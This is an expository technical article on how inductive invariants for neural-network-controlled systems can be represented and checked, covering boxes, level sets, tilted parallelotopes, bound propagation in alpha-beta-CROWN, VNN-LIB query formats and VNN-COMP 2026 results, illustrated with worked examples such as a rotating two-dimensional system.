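# Representations of inductive invariants for neural network verification and their expressiveness

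## What an inductive invariant is and why its form matters

An inductive invariant of a system is a set of states that contains every initial state and no unsafe state, and that the system cannot leave in any step. Finding such a set proves that the system never reaches an unsafe state. Computer scientists first used the idea to prove programs correct, and Ranzato (2020), in *Decidability and Synthesis of Abstract Inductive Invariants*, traces it back through Robert Floyd and Peter Naur to Alan Turing. Researchers now also apply it to systems controlled by neural networks, where testing can cover only a few of the situations that may arise.

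To check a set of states, we first need a way to represent it. A box gives each state variable a lower and an upper bound. Other forms are polyhedra, unions of boxes, and level sets, which contain the states where a chosen function is at most some constant. The form determines which sets we can represent, how exactly a computer can check them, and which tools we can use.

### Systems with a neural network in the loop

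A state assigns a value to each variable of a system, such as the position and speed of a car. A transition is a pair of states in which the second, called the successor, can follow the first in one step. A state may have many successors when wind or noise affects the system. In *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Zhou and Tripakis, 2023), Init describes the initial states, Next the transitions and Safe the safe states. A trace starts at an initial state and follows transitions forever, and a state is reachable if some trace passes through it. The paper's smallest example is a counter s that starts at 0, increases by 1 at each step and returns to 0 after 3. Its reachable states are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and Safe is the condition 0 ≤ s ≤ 3.

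A neural network is a function computed in layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants and applies an activation function to the result. A ReLU network uses ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, though some layers, usually the last, may not apply it. The arithmetic is easy to follow, but it is hard to see what function it computes. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, compares two small networks of the same shape. One, with weights of 1, −1 and 0, computes the larger of its two inputs. The other, with weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, turns (3, 2) into 3.049 and (4, 9) into 9.026, and it is much less clear what function it computes.

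In a neural network controlled system, the network takes the current state as input and outputs an action, and the environment uses both to produce the next state, which is then fed back to the network. Zhou and Tripakis rebuild their counter as such a system, in which the network outputs a number a, and the environment resets s to 0 if a ≥ 0 and adds 1 to s if a < 0. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) gives a more realistic example, in which a car drives along a straight road in a crosswind. A network takes the two latest readings from a noisy position sensor and returns a change of velocity. The wind shifts by at most 1 per unit of time, and the sensor errs by at most 0.25. The verification question is whether the car ever leaves the road.

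*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) points out that a controller may be robust at every step and still reach an unsafe state, because small errors compound over a long run. A proof of safety therefore has to cover the whole control loop, not just the network.

### Three conditions, and why they cover unlimited time

Call a set that someone has proposed as an inductive invariant, but that nobody has checked yet, a candidate, and write Inv for it. Write Inv′ for the same condition applied to the next state. The candidate is an inductive invariant if three conditions hold:

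- Init implies Inv: every initial state is in the set.
- Inv and Next imply Inv′: every successor of a state in the set is in the set.
- Inv implies Safe: every state in the set is safe.

The first state of any trace is in the set by the first condition. By the second condition, if the state at step n is in the set, so is the state at step n + 1. By induction, every state in the trace is in the set, and is therefore safe by the third condition. This argument holds for traces of any length, although the second condition concerns only one step.

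The second condition is the harder one to check. This inductiveness check requires reasoning about the network and the environment together over every state in the candidate, including states the system never visits. Control engineers call a set that meets this condition a forward-invariant set. Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, look for such sets on behalf of a regulator who must certify a vendor's finished controller without changing it.

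Most tools for these systems instead start from the initial states and compute a set that encloses all states after one step, then after two, and so on up to a fixed limit. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) includes that limit, a time horizon T, in its definition of a safe system. The benchmarks for the field's yearly tool competition, described in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), also have time horizons. One tests whether a car avoids a collision in the 5 seconds after the car in front slows down, and another tests whether an oscillating cart stays within bounds for 20 seconds. Proving the first property does not rule out a collision in the sixth second. Extending the horizon takes more computing time and reduces accuracy, since each enclosure is a little too large and the next one builds on it.

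Zhou and Tripakis encountered this problem with a point that a network guides through a two-dimensional maze. They used two reachability tools, NNV and JuliaReach, to try to prove 50 steps safe for nine networks of different sizes. Each tool failed on two of the nine because its enclosures extended beyond the safe region. An inductive invariant proved all of those systems safe for unlimited time, in about three seconds or less per network.

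Reachability tools also have an advantage over the inductive method, which depends on someone guessing a good candidate invariant. They need no candidate. For one of the nine networks, the candidate turned out not to be inductive, although NNV completed its 50 steps without difficulty.

### A rotating system

A system with two variables is enough to show how a true safety property can fail the inductiveness check. Each step takes the point (x, y) to

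(x′, y′) = 0.5657 · (x − y, x + y),

where 0.5657 is 0.8 divided by √2, rounded. The effect is a turn by 45 degrees around the origin together with a shrinking by the factor 0.8. Init is the box |x|, |y| ≤ 0.4, and Safe is the box |x|, |y| ≤ 1.

A small ReLU network can compute this map exactly, because z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) for every number z. (Bollig's network for computing the larger of two numbers uses the same identity to pass one input through unchanged.) Four neurons compute ReLU(x − y), ReLU(y − x), ReLU(x + y) and ReLU(−x − y). The output layer subtracts the second from the first and the fourth from the third, and multiplies both differences by 0.5657. The network outputs the next position as its action, and the environment moves the point there.

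Safe holds at every reachable state. Since (x − y)² + (x + y)² = 2(x² + y²), each step multiplies the distance from the origin by 0.5657 · √2 = 0.8. The farthest initial states are the corners of Init, at distance 0.566. No later state is farther out, and |x| and |y| are at most the distance, so neither ever exceeds 0.566.

Yet Safe is not inductive, because it contains the corner (1, 1) but not its successor, (0, 1.131). Safe is still an invariant because it holds at all reachable states, but an inductive invariant must also contain the successor of each of its states, even the unreachable ones.

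A state like (1, 1) is called a counterexample to induction, a standard term that *CIll* (Su, Bu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on checking hardware designs, also uses. If the property is a true invariant, every such state must be unreachable, since otherwise the system could reach it and then violate the property. Here, (1, 1) is unreachable because it lies at distance 1.414 and the system never gets beyond 0.566. A failed inductiveness check therefore shows that the candidate contains counterexamples to induction, which is not by itself evidence of danger. The usual response is to look for a smaller set inside Safe that excludes them.

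For a safe system such a set always exists, because the set of all reachable states contains Init, no step leaves it, and it lies within Safe. Ranzato therefore starts from the principle that Safe holds at all reachable states if and only if some inductive invariant exists. In the rotating system, the reachable states form an eight-pointed star, the union of the initial square and its first successor. But the reachable states of a loop with a trained network may have no usable description, and for most interesting classes of systems no algorithm can decide in every case whether an inductive invariant exists. People therefore search among sets of some restricted form, which may not include an inductive invariant even when the system is safe.

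### What a form must support

A form has to allow four things. The first is describing a suitable set, and the description must be short enough to use. A box in n dimensions takes only 2n numbers. By contrast, Su and colleagues give a small circuit whose proof needs the fact that r1 + r2 = r3 + r4 for four of its registers. If a tool can write invariants only as lists of clauses over the registers' individual bits, the number of clauses it needs grows exponentially with the width of the registers, so it can describe the set in principle but not in practice.

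The next step is to compute an over-approximation of the successors, a set guaranteed to contain them all. Existing software narrows the choice of form for the candidate invariant. α,β-CROWN, a leading neural network verifier, accepts only a box as the region of inputs and tests whether the outputs satisfy a list of linear inequalities. A user can therefore enter a box candidate and check whether the outputs land in the same box. Song and colleagues take advantage of this, but they think it unlikely that a strongly nonlinear system has a box as its invariant set.

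The third operation is testing containment. A proof uses it three times, to check that Init lies in the candidate, that the candidate's successors lie in the candidate, and that the candidate lies in Safe. For two boxes, the test takes 2n comparisons. For a union of boxes, checking each box separately is not enough, because a set of successors can lie inside the union without lying inside any one box.

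Finally, a form should be easy to split into pieces of the same form. Akinwande and colleagues note that bounds over a large region are often correct but too loose to prove anything. The common remedy is to split the region and bound each piece separately. The pieces need not be inductive themselves, because the successors of a piece may land anywhere in the whole candidate. Cutting a box at its midpoint gives two boxes, and Zhou and Tripakis split boxes this way in each dimension. Half a disc is not a disc, so a tool that works with discs has to cover the pieces with something else.

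### Expressiveness and precision

A proof attempt on a safe system can fail for two reasons. The system may have no inductive invariant of the chosen form, which is a lack of expressiveness. Or the candidate may be an inductive invariant, but the computed set of successors is so much larger than the true one that the check fails, which is a lack of precision.

Boxes on the rotating system have the first problem. The successors of the box |x|, |y| ≤ r form a square standing on its corner, and the smallest box around that square is |x|, |y| ≤ 1.131r. Any inductive box that contains Init must therefore contain the box with half-width 0.4525, then the smallest box around that box's successors, and so on. At the eighth round the half-width is 1.07, which is outside Safe, so no box can prove this system safe, though a disc around the origin can. Tighter bounds would not help, because simple interval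 arithmetic on the four-neuron network already returns the smallest box around the successors.

The same numbers apply to a reachability tool that draws a new box after each step. After eight steps the true set of states is a square with half-width 0.067, and the tool's box is sixteen times as wide. Numerical analysts call this the wrapping effect. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (2022) traces the growth to the map's matrix with all its minus signs removed. For the rotating system that leaves 0.5657 · (x + y, x + y), which multiplies (1, 1) by 1.131. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, derive the factor λ(|cos θ| + |sin θ|) for any rotation by an angle θ with shrinking by λ. They also distinguish loss within a step, when the computed box is larger than necessary, from loss across steps, when even the tightest box at one step leads to a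 box at the next that is no longer the tightest. The rotating system's loss is large and arises entirely across steps.

The counter shows how an imprecise check can fail on a valid inductive invariant. Suppose the network outputs −1 at the states 0, 1 and 2, and 1 at the state 3. The candidate 0 ≤ s ≤ 3 is then an inductive invariant, and any form that has intervals can describe it. Zhou and Tripakis consider a check that first computes which actions the network can take anywhere in the candidate, and then passes only the result, "−1 or 1", to the analysis of the environment. This loses the link between state and action, so the action −1 seems possible at the state 3. The successor would be 4, which is outside the candidate, so the check fails because of a step that the system never takes. Splitting the candidate into 0 ≤ s ≤ 2 and s = 3, and tracking the network's output separately for each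 part, makes the check succeed.

It is not always possible to tell the two failures apart, but Ranzato proves a result that helps for forms in which every set has a smallest enclosing member. Boxes are such a form, but polygons are not, because any polygon around a disc can be trimmed to a smaller one that still encloses it. For forms of this kind, an inductive invariant that proves the property exists if and only if the computation that takes the smallest enclosure at every step proves it. If that computation fails, as it does for boxes on the rotating system, no invariant of that form proves the property, and only a different form will help. If a looser computation fails, a suitable invariant of that form may still exist, so it may be worth splitting the candidate or tightening the bounds before giving up on the form.

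## What neural network verifiers can be asked

A neural network verifier takes a network, a region of inputs and a constraint on the outputs. It looks for a counterexample, an input in the region whose output breaks the constraint. It finds one, proves that none exists, or reaches its time limit without an answer.

If the candidate is a box and the network's output is the next state, the inductiveness check is a query of this kind. In most systems, the next state also depends on the environment's dynamics, and the candidate may not be a box. Whether a verifier is still useful then depends on how it computes bounds and what its input format can express.

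### Bounds on a two-neuron network

Consider a system with one state variable x and the next state

x′ = ReLU(2x + 1) − 2 · ReLU(x).

Suppose a network with two neurons computes the next state x′ from x, and the candidate invariant is the box −1 ≤ x ≤ 1. A sketch of the function shows that x′ is 0 up to x = −0.5, rises to 1 at x = 0, and stays at 1 after that, so x′ is always in the box and the candidate is inductive. Nobody can sketch a network with thousands of neurons and several inputs, so verifiers use bound propagation, which passes guaranteed bounds through the network layer by layer.

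The simplest kind uses intervals. If x lies between −1 and 1, then 2x + 1 lies between −1 and 3, the first neuron outputs something between 0 and 3, and the second something between 0 and 1. So x′ lies between 0 − 2 = −2 and 3 − 0 = 3. These bounds are correct but useless here. The lower bound combines the smallest output of the first neuron with the largest output of the second, but no single x produces both.

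Linear bound propagation keeps track of x. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain the version that α,β-CROWN uses. Suppose a neuron's input z ranges from l to u. If the range does not include both signs, ReLU(z) is simply z or 0. Otherwise its graph has a kink, and two straight lines enclose it:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any slope α between 0 and 1.

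The method starts at the output and works backwards. For an upper bound on the output, it replaces a neuron by its upper line if the neuron has a positive weight and by its lower line if the weight is negative. In the example, the first neuron is at most 0.75 · (2x + 2) = 1.5x + 1.5, and the second is at least αx. This gives

x′ ≤ 1.5x + 1.5 − 2αx.

With α = 1, the right-hand side is 1.5 − 0.5x, which reaches 2 at x = −1. With α = 0.75, the terms in x cancel and the bound is 1.5. The lower bound works the same way, and its best slope gives −0.5. α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, and the α in its name refers to these slopes.

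A poorly chosen slope α can make linear bounds looser than interval bounds. The network for the rotating system uses the identity z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z). For z between −1 and 1, the interval bounds on this expression are exact, but the linear lower bound is −2 when α = 1. When α = 0, it is −1, which is exact.

### Splitting the box

Even the best linear bounds only show that x′ is between −0.5 and 1.5, and that interval is not contained in the candidate invariant. Splitting the box at x = 0 tightens the bounds.

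| Bounds on x′ | −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 | −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 | 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −2 to 3 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 3 |
| Linear bounds, best slopes | −0.5 to 1.5 | 0 to 1 | exactly 1 |
| True range | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | exactly 1 |

On the right half neither neuron's input changes sign, so both neurons are linear and x′ = 2x + 1 − 2x = 1. The linear method cancels the 2x terms, and one cut completes the proof. The interval method cannot complete it with any number of cuts, because on a piece of width w in the right half it gives an upper bound of 1 + 2w, which is above 1 however small the piece is.

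Branch and bound automates the splitting. The program keeps a list of unproved boxes, computes bounds on each, drops those that the bounds prove, and halves the rest. According to Li and colleagues, α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. It may cut the longest side of a box, or the side where width times the coefficient in the linear bound is largest, because that side affects the bound most. Some verifiers also split on neurons, treating positive and negative inputs to a neuron as separate cases. This works better for networks with many inputs, because the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of network inputs.

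*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools in this yearly competition, which give an idea of how much splitting matters. One tool, SuperSimple, is a deliberately plain baseline that searches for counterexamples and then computes linear bounds with optimized slopes, without any splitting. On ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions, SuperSimple proved 54 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 139. On cersyve, a set of control problems, SuperSimple proved none and α,β-CROWN proved six.

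### What a VNN-LIB query can express

Most verifiers read the network in ONNX, a common format for trained networks, and the query in VNN-LIB. A VNN-LIB query describes a counterexample. For the two-neuron system, it would require X0 ≥ −1 and X0 ≤ 1 for the input, and either Y0 < −1 or Y0 > 1 for the output. If no input satisfies the query, the candidate is inductive.

According to *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), version 1.0 of the VNN-LIB format has no formal grammar, so solvers accept incompatible variants, and users cannot state whether numbers are real or floating-point. Version 1.0 also covers only one network with one input vector and one output vector, so anyone with a property of two networks has to merge them into one file first, and then verifies a different file from the one that will run.

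Several VNN-COMP benchmarks contain workarounds of this kind. In LinearizeNN, the constraint compares the network's output with a linear function of its input. The benchmark's designers added a connection that copies the input to the output, so the constraint can be written over outputs alone. In ml4acopf, networks predict settings for a power grid, and the physical constraints contain sines and cosines. VNN-LIB doesn't have these functions, so the designers built the constraints into the network.

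Version 2.0, which Roy and colleagues described in May 2026, removes many of these restrictions. A query first declares one or more networks, with the type and shape of each input and output. It can use the same network several times by marking a declaration as "equal-to" an earlier one, and it can mark a network as "isomorphic-to" an earlier one if they have the same structure but different weights. A solver can use these marks to reuse bounds from one copy for another. A query can also refer to values in hidden layers.

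The conditions may add, subtract and multiply any of these values and compare the results. This is enough to express an inductiveness check when the environment's dynamics are polynomial. For instance, if a cart's speed changes from v to v + 0.1a, the query can specify a state in the candidate invariant where v + 0.1a exceeds the speed limit. With two copies of the controller, it can also describe two consecutive steps by requiring the second copy's input to equal the state after the first step. The grammar still has no sine or division, and every variable must belong to a declared network, so a disturbance such as wind must be represented as an input to some network.

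Sources disagree about how much of the arithmetic in version 2.0 is new. Roy and colleagues write that 2.0 has the same arithmetic operations as 1.0, whereas Ladner and colleagues list linear arithmetic among the things 1.0 could not express. Version 1.0 has no official grammar, so it is hard to tell who is right, but the LinearizeNN workaround suggests that benchmark designers could not rely on linear arithmetic being supported.

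Version 2.0 also has a special type, "real". Networks run in floating-point arithmetic, but many verifiers treat them as functions on the real numbers, so a proof may not hold for the network as it runs. Whoever writes a query explicitly accepts this risk by choosing "real".

### What solvers handled in 2026

A query language can express more than any solver supports. VNN-LIB 2.0 allows for this by letting a tool declare which queries it accepts, for example only those about a single network.

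In VNN-COMP 2026, a tool earned 10 points for each correct answer and lost 150 for each wrong one. All 24 benchmarks in the main track came in both versions of VNN-LIB, and tools fell back to 1.0 when they met constructs they did not know. The main track therefore reveals little about support for the new features. Four benchmarks in the second track are more informative, because they came only in version 2.0:

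| Instances solved, out of 50 | Nonlinear cruise control | Isomorphic networks | Monotonicity | Smart turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Vibecheck | 49 | 38 | 50 | 50 |
| PyRAT | 49 | 40 | 50 | 0 |
| NNV | 19 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| CORA | 0 | 32 | 47 | 0 |
| n2v | 39 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The other seven tools solved none of these 200 instances. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved instances in all four sets. Every answer for monotonicity and smart turn was a counterexample, so those results give no evidence that the tools can prove such properties. On the isomorphic networks, α,β-CROWN proved 46 properties. The organizers want to move entirely to version 2.0 in 2027.

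In the cruise control results, α,β-CROWN proved 34 of the 50 properties, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 17 counterexamples, so at least one property received both answers. None of these tools lost points, probably because of a rounding rule. Under this rule, a counterexample that breaks the output constraint only within a tolerance of 0.0001 earns full points but does not count against another tool's proof. Someone who needs an inductive invariant should therefore leave a margin at its boundary.

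### Putting the environment into the graph

For the counter in the previous section, no condition on the action alone was enough to prove inductiveness. Zhou and Tripakis concluded in 2023 that existing tools could not check the full condition in practice. General-purpose SMT solvers, which decide whether a logical formula with arithmetic can be satisfied, can handle the environment. But in their experiments, checking the network and environment together took more than an hour for every network larger than two layers of 56 neurons. Neural network verifiers could handle larger networks but could not represent the environment, especially a nondeterministic one, in which a state and an action can have several successors. Zhou and Tripakis therefore split the check between the two kinds of tool, a method that belongs with unions of boxes.

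The tutorial by Li and colleagues takes a different route. α,β-CROWN proves statements of the form

F(x) > 0 for all x in a box,

where F can be any computation graph made of supported operations. A computation graph breaks a function down into elementary steps and records which results feed into which later steps. A neural network is one example, but the graph may also contain the environment. If π is the controller and f the environment, the graph computes g(x) = f(x, π(x)). A box candidate then needs two inequalities per state variable, one for each side of the box.

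The combined graph preserves the action's dependence on the state. Suppose a controller outputs a = −0.5x and the environment computes x′ = x + a, with x between −1 and 1. If we bound the controller first and pass only the bounds on a to the environment, a lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and x′ appears to range from −1.5 to 1.5. Linear bound propagation through the combined graph finds x′ = 0.5x, which lies between −0.5 and 0.5.

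Disturbances become additional inputs to the graph. If wind adds some w between −0.3 and 0.3, the graph computes x′ = 0.5x + w, and the verifier bounds x′ over the box of all pairs (x, w). The resulting bounds, −0.8 to 0.8, hold for every w in that range, so the candidate is inductive. In the example of the car in a crosswind, the change in the wind and the sensor error would be two such inputs. Each one adds a dimension that the verifier may have to split.

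The supported operations include division, square roots, exponentials, sines and cosines, and the tool needs only a pair of linear bounds for each. These bounds introduce their own error. For a product xy with both factors between −r and r, one standard lower bound is −rx − ry − r², which is too low by r² at the origin. Halving the sides of the box reduces this error to a quarter, so splitting the box tightens the bounds on the environment as well as those on the network.

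Environments that switch between rules are harder to encode, because the operations Li and colleagues list do not include an "if". The user can often move the switch into the specification, since α,β-CROWN also accepts inequalities combined with "and" and "or". For the counter, the graph would output a and s + 1, and the specification would require "a > 0 or s + 1 < 3.5". A verifier that treats s as a real number might still find a false counterexample, such as s = 2.7, so the user would have to enter each of the four states as a box of width zero.

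So the obstacle Zhou and Tripakis described has largely disappeared for environments that can be written as a function of state, action and bounded disturbances. It remains when the environment is available only as a logical relation between the old and new state, or as a simulator whose code can't be converted into a graph.

Because F(x) > 0 is a strict inequality, the tool cannot prove the bound x′ ≤ 1 in the two-neuron system, where x′ reaches exactly 1 and 1 − x′ > 0 is therefore false. The wider candidate −1.1 ≤ x ≤ 1.1 works because its successors still lie between 0 and 1.

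### Candidates that are not boxes

α,β-CROWN needs a box as its domain, but many useful candidates have other shapes. The disc x² + y² ≤ 1, for example, is an inductive invariant of the rotating system, which shrinks distances by the factor 0.8 at each step.

The smallest box around this disc is |x|, |y| ≤ 1. The simplest check, that every state in the box moves into the disc, fails at the corner (1, 1), the counterexample to induction from the previous section. The corner is outside the candidate, so its successor is irrelevant. Li and colleagues warn that checks over a whole box tend to fail for this reason even when the candidate is valid.

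Instead, they keep the box as the domain and turn the premise into an alternative. "If the state is in the candidate, then so is its successor" means the same as "the state is outside the candidate, or its successor is inside". For the disc, the verifier has to prove that every state in the box satisfies

x² + y² > 1 or x′² + y′² < 1.

This works for any candidate of the form V(x) ≤ c if the graph can compute V. If the box cuts off part of that set, the candidate is only the part inside the box, and the verifier must also prove that successors of its states stay in the box. Disturbance sets that are not boxes can be handled the same way, by adding "or the disturbance is not allowed" to the condition. Li and colleagues usually prove a stronger property than inductiveness, that V shrinks by a fixed factor at every step, which also shows that the system settles down.

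This adds work, some of it on states outside the candidate. A disc fills 79% of the smallest square around it, but a six-dimensional ball fills only 8% of its box. If the candidate is such a ball, the verifier has to show that the other 92% of the box lies outside it.

Most of the splitting happens near the boundary. The verifier can discard a piece of the box once it proves one of the two alternatives for the entire piece. In the rotating system, it can discard any piece that lies entirely outside the circle of radius 1 or entirely inside the circle of radius 1.25, which shrinks to radius 0.8 · 1.25 = 1 in one step. Any piece with a diagonal shorter than 0.25 meets one of these conditions, so a grid of 12 by 12 squares is enough if the bounds on each square are exact. With the same shrinking factor in six dimensions, the same argument gives a grid of 20⁶ = 64 million pieces. Branch and bound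 needs far fewer because it makes small pieces only where necessary, but the number still grows quickly with the dimension.

The gap between the two circles comes from the shrinking. With a factor of 0.99, the gap would be only 0.01 wide, and the pieces near the circle would have to be correspondingly small. If the system rotated without shrinking, the disc would still be an inductive invariant, but the method could not prove it. A state on the circle would stay on the circle, so neither inequality would hold there, and no amount of splitting would let the verifier prove a piece that crosses the circle.

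The method can succeed in moderate dimensions when there is enough room at the boundary. The VNN-COMP benchmark lsnc_relu concerns a controller for a simulated quadrotor with six state variables. Its premises are rings of the form c₁ < V(x) < c₂, where V is itself a neural network, and a small ReLU network replaces the quadrotor's equations. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck were the only tools to prove any of the 80 properties. Each proved 68 and found counterexamples to the other 12, with an average time limit of under half a minute.

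## Single boxes, aligned or tilted

A box in n dimensions has n lower bounds ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ and n upper bounds u₁, …, uₙ. How to check that it is an inductive invariant depends on whether the system moves in steps or continuously.

### Checking a box in discrete time

If f takes each state to its successor, the box is inductive when

ℓᵢ ≤ fᵢ(x) ≤ uᵢ for every state x in the box and every i.

For a linear map with matrix T, we can check these 2n inequalities by hand. Xie and Alanwar show that over a box with centre c and half-widths r, the i-th coordinate of Tx ranges exactly over (Tc)ᵢ ± Σⱼ |Tᵢⱼ| rⱼ. A box centred at the origin is therefore inductive exactly when |T|r ≤ r, where |T| contains the absolute values of T's entries. One of their examples takes (x, y) to 0.4 · (x − y, y − x). This maps the square of half-width r into the square of half-width 0.8r, so every such square is inductive. The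 minus signs don't prevent this, and replacing y with −y removes them. In the rotating system, which computes x − y and x + y, reversing an axis only moves the minus sign elsewhere.

If a system is monotone, even a nonlinear one, checking two states is enough to tell whether a box is inductive. A system is monotone if raising a state variable never lowers any variable of the next state, as in the traffic networks in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026). Every state in the box lies between the corners ℓ and u, so its successor lies between f(ℓ) and f(u). The box is therefore inductive if and only if f(ℓ) ≥ ℓ and f(u) ≤ u, which two simulator runs can check.

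Otherwise a verifier has to bound f over the whole box, and usually has to split it. Ye, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems*, consider candidates that may consist of several boxes. They prove that if the computed bounds shrink to a point as the pieces shrink, and a state's successor lies strictly inside the candidate, then every small enough piece around that state passes. This result doesn't cover the two-neuron system of the previous section, where successors lie on the boundary at 1 and no number of cuts completed the interval proof.

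A discrete-time check covers only the moments when the controller acts, but a real vehicle keeps moving between them. Song and colleagues bound how far the state can drift from its last sampled value, enlarge the box by that amount, and require the enlarged box to avoid all unsafe states.

### Checking a box in continuous time

In continuous time, the equations give the velocity of the state instead of the next state. A continuous path cannot leave a box without crossing a face, so only the faces need checking. Where xᵢ is at its upper bound, its velocity must not be positive, and where it is at its lower bound, its velocity must not be negative. If these conditions hold, the box is invariant by Nagumo's theorem.

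Consider the system

ẋ = −2x + y + w₁, ẏ = x − 2y + w₂,

where the dots denote velocities and the disturbances w₁ and w₂ lie between −0.1 and 0.1. On the right face of the square |x|, |y| ≤ r, x equals r and y is at most r, so ẋ ≤ −2r + r + 0.1 = 0.1 − r. The other three faces give the same condition by symmetry, and the square is invariant if r ≥ 0.1.

With a network in the loop, nobody can read off the largest velocity on a face. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems*, use an inclusion function, which takes a box and returns intervals guaranteed to contain the velocities at every state in it. They build it from CROWN, the linear bound propagation behind α,β-CROWN, which encloses the controller N between two parallel linear functions:

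Cx + d₁ ≤ N(x) ≤ Cx + d₂.

They also bound the derivatives of the environment, which measure how strongly the velocity responds to the state and to the action. Combining these bounds with C keeps the link between state and action, as the combined graph in the previous section does.

If the inclusion function returns the tightest possible intervals, the check succeeds exactly when the box is invariant. Harapanahalli and colleagues note that a mixed-integer linear program (linear optimization in which some variables must be whole numbers) can compute those intervals for a linear environment and a ReLU network.

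### A family of boxes from one trajectory

The check produces 2n numbers, one for each face, and we can treat them as the velocities of the faces. The lower bound on ẋᵢ over the face at ℓᵢ becomes the velocity of ℓᵢ, and the upper bound on ẋᵢ over the face at uᵢ becomes the velocity of uᵢ. This defines a new system, called the embedding system, whose states are boxes. It has 2n variables and no disturbances. A box passes the check if no face is moving outward, so checking a box takes a single evaluation of the embedding system.

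Harapanahalli and colleagues prove that a box that passes the check leads to other invariant boxes, provided the inclusion function never returns a wider interval for a smaller box. If the embedding system starts at a box that passes, the faces keep moving inward or stand still, and every box along the way is invariant. The boxes converge to a limit box that attracts every trajectory from the first one. In the example above, the half-width follows ṙ = 0.1 − r. From r = 1 it falls towards 0.1, so the state settles within 0.1 of the origin in each variable despite the disturbances. Running the embedding system backwards gives larger invariant boxes until one fails the check. Larger boxes can cover a large set of initial states, while smaller ones can fit inside a small safe set.

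### Tilting the box

Many mechanical systems have no invariant box under any controller. *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs* (Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2024) gives the standard example of an object with position p and velocity v, where the controller sets the force. At the corner p = v = 1 of the box |p|, |v| ≤ 1, the position is increasing at speed 1, and the object leaves the box because the force cannot change the velocity instantly. In discrete time, if the next position is p + 0.1v, the next positions from a box of widths w₁ and w₂ span w₁ + 0.1w₂, which is more than w₁, so some of them fall outside the box.

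A change of coordinates can fix this. With the force −2p − 3v, the quantities 2p + v and p + v each decay on their own:

d/dt (2p + v) = −(2p + v), d/dt (p + v) = −2(p + v).

Any box around the origin in these two quantities is therefore invariant, for example |2p + v| ≤ 0.5 and |p + v| ≤ 0.5. In terms of p and v, this set is a parallelogram that excludes the states that caused the problem with the axis-aligned box, those with a large position and a velocity in the same direction.

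In n dimensions, the shape is a parallelotope, which has n pairs of parallel facets. To check one, Harapanahalli and colleagues choose an invertible matrix T and apply the box check in the coordinates y = Tx. The network takes the original coordinates as input, so they put T⁻¹ in front of it as an extra linear layer. A natural T comes from linearizing the system near its resting point and taking coordinates in which the linear system separates, as in the example. They still bound the environment's derivatives in the original coordinates, because the transformed equations are often complicated and give loose bounds.

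The method was tested on two vehicles in a plane, with eight state variables in total. A ReLU network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons steers the leader, and the other vehicle follows it using a simple formula. Disturbances of up to 0.005 act on each acceleration. Checking the first parallelotope took 0.38 seconds, and following the embedding system forwards and backwards in time gave a family of 93 nested parallelotopes in 40.28 seconds.

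These sets are small. The network had learned to drive to the origin around four circular obstacles, whose nearest edge is more than 3 units away. In the first parallelotope, the leader's position is within 0.06 of the resting point in each direction. The proof therefore covers vehicles that have nearly arrived, not the drive past the obstacles. The example also suits the method because all eight coordinates decay without oscillating near the resting point.

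Song and colleagues object that the method checks a parallelotope but gives no way to find another when the check fails. The nested family does not solve this problem, because constructing it requires a parallelotope that has already passed the check. Song and colleagues instead bend the box with a second, invertible network. Harapanahalli and Coogan keep the facets flat and add more of them by lifting the system into a higher-dimensional space.

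### Why the rotating system has no invariant parallelogram

For the rotating system, the calculation in the first section ruled out every box that contains Init and lies within Safe. A short argument rules out all other bounded boxes as well. Take a box of widths w₁ and w₂ anywhere in the plane. Over this box, x − y and x + y both range over an interval of length w₁ + w₂, so the set of successors is 0.5657(w₁ + w₂) wide in both directions. If the successors lie in the box, then

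0.5657(w₁ + w₂) ≤ w₁ and 0.5657(w₁ + w₂) ≤ w₂.

Adding the two inequalities gives 1.131(w₁ + w₂) ≤ w₁ + w₂, which holds only if both widths are zero, so the only inductive box is the origin.

Tilting the box does not help. Suppose some parallelogram were inductive, and choose coordinates in which it is a square of half-width 1. Let the map's matrix in these coordinates have rows (a, b) and (c, d). The set of successors is |a| + |b| times as wide as the square in one direction and |c| + |d| times as wide in the other, so both sums are at most 1.

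A change of coordinates alters the four entries but not the trace a + d or the determinant ad − bc. For the rotating system these are 1.131 and 0.64. Neither a nor d can exceed 1, so both must be positive to add up to 1.131. Since |b| ≤ 1 − a and |c| ≤ 1 − d,

|bc| ≤ (1 − a)(1 − d) = 1 − 1.131 + ad = ad − 0.131.

The determinant requires |bc| ≥ 0.64 − ad. Combining this with the upper bound |bc| ≤ ad − 0.131 gives 0.64 − ad ≤ ad − 0.131, so ad is at least 0.385. But a and d add up to 1.131, so their product is at most 0.5657² = 0.32, and therefore no parallelogram is inductive.

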